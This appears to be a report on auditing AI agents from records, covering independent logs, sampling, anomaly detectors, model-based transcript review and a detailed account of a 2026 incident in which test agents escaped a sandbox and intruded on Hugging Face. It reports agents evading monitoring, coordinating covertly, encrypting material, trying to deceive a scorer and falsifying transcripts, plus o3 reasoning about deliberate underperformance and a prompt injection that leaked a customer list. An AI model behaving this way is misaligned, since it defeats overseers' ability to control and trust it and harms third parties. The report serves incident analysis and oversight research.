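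For this firm, the mail gateway and the payment system are the obvious places to start. The refund task requires two kinds of action with outside consequences, and these systems cover both without depending on the harness. Zhao recommends naming an independent writer for each class of consequential action and keeping only the fields needed for the check.

### Losing entries under heavy load

An independent record can have gaps too, even if everyone involved is honest. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which several programs add entries to one shared ledger file. The ledger recorded every step when actions ran one at a time, but it lost entries without warning when programs wrote to it at the same time.

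| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 damaged lines, which the software silently skipped when it read the file. When the programs took turns and saved each entry to disk before continuing, repeated tests with up to eight writers lost no entries, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

These figures come from one researcher's preprint and one Windows computer, so they don't predict how many entries a commercial mail gateway would lose, but they show that a test with one agent can miss a serious fault. At the two-writer rate, a gateway would lose the entry for about one of the refund task's eleven e-mails. The comparison would then raise a false alarm if the harness had logged that e-mail, or miss the omission if it hadn't.

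The effect of overload depends on where actions are recorded. A model gateway that can't keep up must either delay the agent or let requests through unrecorded. Dai and colleagues' proxy added a median of about a millisecond in 300 timed calls, but they did not test how much load it could handle. A mail gateway can hold messages until it has saved their entries, since a short delay rarely matters for e-mail. A busy network gateway can't hold traffic as long, and its operator may be tempted to record only a sample of connections, which can't rule out an unlogged action.

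If an authorization server loses log entries, a permitted action can look forbidden, as in Zhao's example of the lost hour of logs. At a payment system, a timeout is the more likely problem. The harness may retry a refund because it never received the first reply, so its log shows two attempts while the payment system shows one refund. The comparison needs a rule for such retries, or the investigator will waste time on them.

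Finding entries can also become slow. In Jing's system, looking up the oldest entry in a ledger of 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, and looking up a new one took 164. Reading the file backwards cut the time for a new entry to under a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228. A firm that compares logs all day should index them instead of searching the whole file for each e-mail.

The gateway can number each e-mail before sending it so that the firm can detect missing log entries. If the saved log jumps from 5,529 to 5,531, the firm knows an entry is missing, even if it doesn't know what the entry contained. Numbering works here because an uncompromised gateway that loses an entry doesn't renumber the others and close the gap. The firm can also send test e-mails at busy times and check that each one appears in the log.

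## Reviewing an agent's behaviour from its records

The mail-order firm now has a harness log, a gateway log and a way to compare them. A reviewer still has to decide what to look for in these records and which of the agent's sessions to open first, because nobody will read every session.

### Settling the question first

Zhao describes a review of a fictional firm whose agent summarises documents and e-mails them to outsiders. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as written, because it does not specify which policy applies, which months it covers or whether a click in a chat window counts as approval. Zhao takes the solution from assurance work, where a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting a job.

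A review then goes roughly in this order:

1. Fix the rule and the period. The rule here is version 3 of a policy called P-7. If the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a grant must name the recipient and the file's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant beforehand. The period is March 2026.
2. Collect the records and name their writers. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and computes each file's fingerprint itself.
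3. Join the records by correlation identifier, and check that the recipient and fingerprint match too.
4. Rebuild the sequence of events, since P-7 requires the approval to come before the e-mail.
5. Test each e-mail against the rule.
6. Work out who was responsible for any violation.
7. Report the result, with every question that the records can't settle and the record that would have settled it.

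The reviewer has to settle the rule before reading any records. Otherwise a firm that finds an unapproved e-mail could then decide that the click in the chat window counted as approval. The checkable claim is narrower than the original, because P-7 does not cover e-mails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. The March claim could still be true if the agent pasted a client's secrets into the body of an e-mail.

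The order of events can be hard to reconstruct when they happened close together. For one March e-mail, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the agent logged the sending at 10:02:14. If the two clocks differed by five seconds, the approval might have come after the sending. References between records help establish the order. The agent's entry refers to the approval, so the approval must have existed when the agent wrote the entry.

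### Three verdicts and five states of evidence

The three verdicts, taken from Zhao's proof, are "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable". A claim about many actions is contradicted if even one violation is proven. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise, it is undecidable.

The March case goes through five states, each with different evidence.

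| State | What the reviewer has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration | March claim undecidable |
| B | Matching entries for e-mail tx-19 in all three logs | This e-mail complied |
| C | Delivery of e-mail tx-23 and a chat confirmation, but no grant in a complete grant log | March claim contradicted |
| D | E-mail tx-31 without a grant reference or correlation identifier, and an hour missing from the grant log | Undecidable for this e-mail |
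| E | A signed agent log with three e-mails and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth e-mail |

The configuration in state A lets the agent write to any address and includes an approval step. The reviewer can learn from it what the agent was able to do in March, but not what it did.

In state B, the server's log shows that a user called alvarez approved the grant, the agent's log refers to that grant, and the gateway delivered a file with the same fingerprint to the same recipient. This is good evidence because three different parties wrote it, but it covers only one e-mail. To support the March claim, the reviewer would have to match every other delivery to a grant.

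State C is enough to reject the claim. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant that covers the e-mail. This shows only that nobody gave the approval P-7 requires. Alvarez may still have fully intended to send the file.

State D describes the earlier example, in which an hour of grant logs was lost. If the reviewer reported a violation, she would be assuming that approvals were never given because the records of them are missing.

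This can seem too generous to the operator, because a firm with something to hide would benefit from losing its logs if a lost log always led to "undecidable". Zhao proposes reporting the loss as a record-keeping failure in its own right, which works only if such failures have consequences. For example, the firm's policy could require the identity team to keep every grant for six months. The lost hour would then violate that rule, and reviewers could report the violation without guessing about tx-31.

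In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth e-mail outside its usual route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The reviewer could tell which of these happened if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method, so nobody yet knows how often real reviewers using it would reach the right verdict.

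### From a violation to the people responsible

Several people could share responsibility for tx-23. Alvarez clicked, a developer designed a window that looked like an approval, and the IT team ran a gateway that delivered files without checking for a grant.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. It divides causes into system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as the task and its inputs; and cognitive errors in how the agent understood or decided something. At call 35 of the refund task, the harness let the agent attach any file to a reply (a system factor), the fraudster's e-mail contained a hidden line (a contextual factor), and the agent took that line for an instruction (a cognitive error). Separating these causes is useful because different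 people can fix them. Investigators need more than an activity log to do this, so Ezell and colleagues ask developers and operators to keep system documentation and information about the tools for them.

Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents cooperate. In *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), audits were substantially better at identifying the agent at fault when they used records with added links between agents instead of ordinary protocol logs. More local detail did not by itself establish what caused what. An auditor needs to connect the authority for the task, the actual recipient and route, the first use of that authority and the harm that followed.

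### Choosing which sessions to read

A busy agent may produce thousands of sessions a week. Suppose the firm reads 2% of them at random. If exactly one session is bad, the chance of reading it is 2%. If 50 are bad, the chance of reading at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The firm would have to read about 5.8% of its sessions to raise this chance to 95%. If only one session were bad, it would have to read 95% of them to have the same chance of finding it.

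Reading a random sample of sessions is a fairly good way to notice an agent's habits, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how common a problem is, but it is very unlikely to find a single leak. If a reviewer reads 200 of 10,000 sessions and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% are bad, so there could still be almost 150 bad sessions. This also assumes that she would recognise a bad session, and readers often fail to notice even altered records.

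*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at government institutes, universities and testing organisations, recommends also reviewing sessions picked for a reason, such as those with tool errors, those that finished in suspiciously few steps, and extra examples of rare but serious situations. The mail-order firm might read every session in which the agent exported a table.

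Fixed rules take the least effort to apply to every record. A rule that flags every attachment sent to an outside address would catch call 35 at once. Rules are much worse at interpreting language. Dubois and colleagues searched a model's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which it had refused a cybersecurity task. They found a few cases, but other refusals used none of those words.

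Anomaly scoring ranks sessions by how unusual they are, without needing a list of forbidden actions. Software compares each session's length, tool calls and other features with those of other sessions. The export of the customer table at call 18 would stand out if refund tasks rarely involved exports, but the same leak would look normal if the agent exported the table every time.

False alarms become the main problem when any such detector runs on every action. Suppose 10 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

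- True flags: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False flags: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 flags (0.9%) mark harmful actions. Checking them all at two minutes each would take a reviewer about 34 hours. Catching every harmful action would add one correct flag, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 19 flags, 9 of them correct.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends the opposite priority for rare disasters such as a deleted database, concentrating on avoiding misses because a person can easily weed out the false alarms. That makes sense for a database deletion, which someone can confirm in seconds, but less so for a possible data leak, where the reviewer may have to read a 40-call session to dismiss each flag.

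### Models that read transcripts

An AI model can read far more sessions than a person can. Dubois and colleagues advise giving it detailed definitions with examples and splitting long transcripts. They also advise making it cite the passage behind each judgement, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. In their own test, the model sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of judging it.

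That mistake could be dangerous with a real log. The record of call 12 still contains the fraudster's hidden line, which might mislead the reviewing model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study in which Claude annotated 96 agent runs, treated the text of those runs as data and never as instructions to the annotator. A model told to do this may still follow the hidden line, so the firm should also give the reviewing model no tools. Then the worst it can do is write a wrong report.

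The slides *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describe an automated analysis of 2,184 runs from a collection of 25,000. Some agents took shortcuts. One found the answers to its test online, and another returned a fixed value instead of reproducing a paper's results. Agents that could check a candidate solution were nearly twice as likely to succeed, and most failures came from faulty tool calls, wrongly formatted answers and limits in the environment. The slides don't report how often the automated analysis agreed with human readers, so the examples are more convincing than the percentages.

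In a smaller case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on 50 airline customer-service tasks. Two AI models looked for cases where the test had graded an agent unfairly, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including nine where the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had received. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A firm reviewing its own agent could easily make the same mistake by blaming the agent for breaking a rule that contradicts another rule.

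Other checks against human readers give mixed results. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model's labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 for four kinds of behaviour. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. With only one human reader, it's hard to know whether the model was wrong or the categories were vague.

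*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, reports high overall agreement between a model's ratings of chats and those of human readers. They disagreed on one chat whose last reply was missing from the log. The model gave the missing reply no credit for proactivity, while the human readers inferred from context that it deserved some. The humans' approach was probably better for rating service, but it would be risky in an audit because they filled a gap in the record with what usually happens.

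Some projects compare one model's annotations with another's. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), two models from different companies annotated 10,000 transcripts of chats rather than agent runs, using 63 signals such as a user's frustration or an implicit refusal. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with careful human readers, because both models can make the same mistake. But thorough human reading is slow, and the study describes it as often feasible only with AI help.

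Finding out what a model misses is harder than checking what it flags. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also read a sample of unflagged sessions. In the earlier example, the detector missed one harmful action among almost 99,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 500 of those at random would have only a 0.5% chance of finding it. For such rare events, the firm needs test cases with known harm, which it can plant itself.

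Planted cases have to look natural, or the model may learn to detect that they were planted. In *CatchBench*, a set of tests for methods that audit agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in real runs and found that one version left a telltale mark. A trivial program detected the mark perfectly without analysing the fault, so the researchers did not count those results as evidence.

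### What reviewers can catch before, during and after a run

*CatchBench* mainly tests how much an auditor can find out from a configuration, from part of a run and from a finished run. Some results use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both misses and false alarms. Others use AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

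| Stage | Question | Material | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Does the agent have more access than its task needs? | 1,187 configurations | F1 of 0.70 for an AI model and 0.65 for fixed rules; flagging everything scores 0.60 |
| During | Will this run fail? | 376 coding runs and 660 customer-service runs | Average AUC of 0.82 for coding and 0.65 for customer service |
| After | Did this run fail? | The same runs | AUC of about 0.82 for coding, with stable methods, and 0.67 for customer service |
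| After | Which step was the decisive mistake? | 126 failed runs | 45% correct for the best model in the main comparison; random guessing gets 12% |

The stages test different things, so the scores don't show whether auditing gets easier or harder as a run goes on. The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers built the test. In one of the six sources of configurations, the necessary permission always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item found all 510 excess permissions with no false alarms.

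The early-warning results for coding have a similar weakness, because failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones. After a quarter of the run, a method based on the structure of the agent's steps reached an AUC of 0.74, but one based only on the run's size reached 0.79. The test cuts each run at a quarter of its final length, so the number of steps before the cut indicates how long the whole run will be. This information isn't available when monitoring a live agent. For customer service, where length was little help in predicting failure, no method reached an AUC of 0.70 at any point in the run.

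Agent-specific detectors did not clearly outperform general ones. Without any labelled examples, a general anomaly detector that used only run size and event counts scored 0.765 on the finished coding runs, while a method adapted from research on agents scored 0.767.

Reading the finished transcript helps to locate a mistake, but not reliably. GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45% of failed runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests outside the main comparison. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader, because looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is easier than acting over thousands of steps. This is plausible for a question such as "Did the agent delete a database?", but the *CatchBench* results suggest more caution with "Where did it go wrong?"

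A task can also be harmful without failing. In the refund task, the agent issued all eleven refunds and answered all eleven customers, so a detector of failed runs would probably not have flagged it.

### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes the reviewer has no log, only text that has passed into a report or a ticketing system without the original records. Several agents may have written parts of it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) uses implicit execution tracing to argue that some responsibility can still be recovered. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique in detail.

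Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the odds of each word or word fragment (token) it writes. The change is too small to notice in a sentence but adds up over a longer passage. An auditor who has all the keys gives every token a score x_j(a) for how well token j fits agent a's key, and averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)] / w

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. The auditor looks for points where its lead over the others changes, and marks them as the places where one agent stopped writing and another began.

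With four to six agents, the technique attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly, compared with 19% to 32% for two language models that saw only the text. A fairer comparison is with a statistical method that matched the text against a profile of each agent, without any hidden signal, and attributed 73% to 77% correctly. The hidden signal still improves on that method, but by a smaller margin.

*Auditable Agents* reports separate figures for identifying which agent wrote a passage and which agent caused a failure. For the second, a model had to name the agent responsible for a failed task. With the tracing signal and an intact transcript, it was right in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it went through the text. After the researchers removed the agents' names, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, even with authorship recovered from the signal. Without the signal, accuracy was at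 most 4.2%, which is unsurprising because the transcript no longer named anyone.

The firm would have to set up this technique before anything goes wrong, and the agents' operators would have to cooperate. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not study deliberate forgery. In the refund task, the technique might show whether the refund agent or a sub-agent wrote the reply to the fraudster. The auditor would still not know who received the reply or what was attached, because neither fact is part of the agent's prose.

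### What an agent's stated reasons can show

Many agents write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the harness saves it, an investigator may find a motive that the actions alone don't reveal. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also note that public incident databases usually lack this material, because developers consider it sensitive.

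Two runs can have the same result but very different reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI's o3. In one, the model reasoned that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly" to avoid a penalty for doing too well. In the other, it considered underperforming on purpose but then answered honestly. An evaluator who saw only the second answer would not know that the model had considered underperforming.

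The chain of thought is text that the model produced, and it may leave out what influenced the action. According to Ezell and colleagues, Baker and others found in 2025 that strong training pressure on the chain of thought, such as penalising a model for reasoning about cheating, can lead the model to hide the behaviour. An investigator should therefore take a written plan to do harm seriously, but give much less weight to the absence of one.

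An explanation given afterwards is even weaker evidence. If the employee asks the refund agent the next day why it sent the customer list, the model has only the transcript and its instructions to work from. Its account of call 35 may be sensible, but any other reader of the transcript could have written it. A reviewer should also compare the recipient, file and permission with the rule before reading the agent's reasons, since a persuasive explanation can make a bad action look reasonable. At call 35, the agent might have written, "The customer needs this file to confirm her refund." That would be a useful record of what it wrote at the time, but the customer list would still have gone to a stranger.

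The firm can test whether the hidden line caused the leak by rerunning the task with a dummy mail server. It would keep the model, instructions and e-mails the same, but remove that line in half of the runs. Agents don't behave identically every time, so one run of each kind would prove little. If the agent sent the list in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, the firm would have strong evidence that the line caused the leak. It can run this test only if it kept the original e-mail and the agent's instructions, and can still get the same version of the model.

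## How records worked in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to reconstruct an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but didn't know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI had records of the agents but didn't know they had broken into another company. The two companies didn't realise they were investigating the same incident until 20 July.

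### A test without the usual safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran without several safeguards that protect its public products: filters against dangerous cybersecurity work, the usual standing instructions, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI left the filters off because they would have hidden what the models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

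OpenAI did not screen individual actions, so it depended on the sandbox and on monitoring. The agents fetched software packages from an internal store, and OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential for it, so a log entry under that credential could not by itself show which agent had made a request. In May the agents began leaving notes for one another in the store. At first they didn't have to bypass any access controls, because the shared credential already allowed this.

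### Two alerts before the intrusion

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a scan of many machines for a particular way in) inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

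Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and the responders returned after an alert on 5 July. This time they found an unauthorized user account, add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings, and concluded that agents had administrator-level control. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads. It brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day.

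OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at that time, or how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders at the company had identified the board on 27 June, but the information apparently never reached those leaders. The repairs addressed the weaknesses OpenAI had found in the store. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and were writing to each other through the rebuilt store.

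### The intrusion and Hugging Face's disclosure

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and shared them on the message board. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

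Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company uses a language model to sort signals from its security systems, and that several signals taken together revealed the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines.

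By 16 July, Hugging Face could describe how the attacker got in, which credentials it collected and how it moved between systems. But Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used, and it did not name an operator.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI, unaware that its own agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July.

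On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to an identity service as agents were gaining access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert started OpenAI's investigation, but nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Investigators traced the activity to an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

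The two companies' logs shared no correlation identifier, and the stolen credentials served as one. They worked well because a credential is a long, random string that is very unlikely to appear in two unrelated incidents. The network name belonged to OpenAI, so it might have revealed the connection sooner. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the name, so it's hard to tell whether Hugging Face overlooked a clue.

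This involved a good deal of luck, because the activity that set off the alert on 19 July was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look in the storage account.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company counted about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

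The most useful material came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a code sandbox that another company's customer was running, and they worked from there. While Hugging Face was shutting them out, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. The reconstruction then involved roughly these steps:

1. Work out which shell command or test submission each entry in the sandbox logs recorded.
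2. Match these actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs, including those from the machines that process datasets and from its public interface.
3. Use GLM-5.2 to decode the material that the agents had encrypted, which worked for most of it.
4. Group related actions. This produced about 6,280 clusters.

The sandbox logs recorded what the agents tried to do, and the platform logs recorded what reached Hugging Face's systems. Where the two match, an investigator has an independent record, because neither the agents nor OpenAI wrote the platform logs.

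According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a security vendor's summary, the daily action counts were 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. They add up to 17,613, the total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack. About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs, so the real total may be higher.

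A log entry can also be of little use. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, and staff found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding.

The arguments of each call mattered too. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told the magazine that every destructive call the agent made to a cloud service carried the argument "DryRun=True", which simulates an action without performing it. A log that recorded the names of the calls but not their arguments would have made it look as if the agent was trying to destroy cloud systems.

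Hugging Face also used records to establish what had not happened. It reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Zhao's proof implies that such a claim needs evidence that would have revealed any other access. Two of the checks that noze describes partly provide such evidence. Records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying from an internal database, and the fingerprints of published software packages matched the expected values. The second check is especially good evidence because it examines the packages themselves and doesn't rely on a log recording every change.

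A third party also had a record. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an account by a security vendor, describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools, output and stolen files. The vendor's monitoring service listed 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them. Neither company controlled this copy, so it is a useful check on both, but the uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

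OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records seem to disagree about when an outside sandbox was taken over. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered a command run at 04:01 UTC on 9 July with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox. OpenAI lists its first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34. Both companies probably mean the same sandbox, in which case their records differ by seven and a half hours. OpenAI may have lacked data from the early morning, or it may have set a stricter standard for "confirmed". An investigator with only OpenAI's timeline could date the takeover hours too late.

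### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

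The reviewers worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of which were also in the first set. If the reviewers had accepted the first selection, they would have missed most of the agents.

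To test whether the larger collection of transcripts was complete, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in those days. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of that activity because parts of many were missing. Checking one record against the other was sensible, but OpenAI supplied both, and the reviewers could not query its systems themselves.

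About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The reviewers, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most agents wanted to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's own report is closer to Hugging Face's explanation. The agents' reasoning isn't conclusive, but it's better evidence of their motive than anything Hugging Face could see from outside.

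The reviewers estimated that about 7% of the transcripts were false in places, though OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors read.

No one could read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The reviewers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The reviewers report that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. A second model from a different company would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would presumably have had to let it read the unredacted transcripts.

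The terms of the review deserve some criticism. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published text except the general scope and terms. The reviewers could state at the top whether they thought something important was missing, and they wrote that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had over 100, so readers have to trust the reviewers' paraphrases for the rest.

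In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclose a less formal pressure: METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and the three knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages were affected.

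The review's scope is arguably a bigger problem than the redactions. It left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs, so it doesn't test OpenAI's account of how staff handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers rather than acting as an outside reviewer who publishes.

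### Recording, attributing, noticing and acting

The detection delays in this case range from less than a day to nine days.

| What the agents did | Action | Recognised | Who noticed | From which record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of OpenAI's package store | 26 June | 5 July (9 days) | OpenAI's responders | An alert after an outage, then the store's accounts and settings |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | By 13 July (at most about 2.5 days) | Hugging Face | Security signals that a language model sorted |
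| The same intrusion, seen from OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Credentials in an outside storage account |
| Gained access to OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July (same day) | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Calls to an identity service |

Intervals for other incidents are not directly comparable, because they end at different events. For Australia's Medicare portal, 84 days passed between the action on 18 June and the notification on 10 September. Someone may have recognised the problem well before sending the notice, so 84 days is an upper limit on the detection delay. An incident in a test by the UK AI Security Institute was contained in less than an hour, so it must have been detected even sooner.

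Missing records explain little of the delay at OpenAI, but they did make the later investigation harder. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the reviewers had to estimate them. Resets of the agents' environments had removed parts of many transcripts, and others broke off early.

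The most important thing missing from the records is why a large share of the agents on the message board, including those coordinating the attack, stopped together at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but they don't know which. The stoppage had already weakened the attack considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Without a record of the cause, OpenAI can't count the stoppage as a control that worked or be sure that it would happen again.

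Attribution failed at both companies. The reviewers could match messages to agents because the agents had named themselves and the transcripts contained the text they wrote. That method works only if someone has kept the transcripts. Removing the shared credential from new workloads in early July probably didn't improve attribution much, because OpenAI also describes anonymous access to parts of the rebuilt store. A separate identity for each run would have put the agent's name in the store's own log.

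Hugging Face had a harder problem because the agents used credentials belonging to real users, whose only involvement was having exposed them. Hugging Face also wrote "the agent" throughout its summary, although several hundred agents took part. It could describe the campaign as a whole, but identifying which agent did what required the transcripts held at OpenAI.

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time or treated them as serious enough. Hugging Face says in its disclosure that combining the signals revealed the intrusion, which is consistent with noze's account if the connection was made late. The company has since arranged for a serious alert to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, probably because 11 and 12 July were a weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July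 also fell on weekends. Agents work through weekends, so an operator who relies on detection needs staff who can respond then too.

OpenAI was slower to notice the intrusion. Its account of the discovery begins with the alert on 19 July, eleven days after agents reached the internet from the rebuilt environment.

The failure on 27 June was that no one decided to stop, even though the monitoring tool worked and responders had connected the scan with the right test and identified the message board. Around 26 May, an internal team had also observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. More detailed logs would not have helped in either case, because staff already knew enough to be worried.

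The on-call staff's response was partly understandable, because a test of hacking ability is expected to set off alerts about hacking, and colleagues would soon object to someone who stopped every such test. But the scan targeted OpenAI's research network, not the program the agents were supposed to attack. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

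### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Some of its claims are more convincing than others.

The first is that its filters would have flagged the models' output on ExploitGym. That is almost certainly true, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so the filters would probably also flag an agent that follows the rules. Filtering could keep such tasks away from a public model, but it wouldn't help an operator who has to run the test know when it has got out of control.

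OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Using it during the incident would have counted as screening, because auto-review can block a call or ask the user first. OpenAI also found that using the software and standing instructions from its public coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

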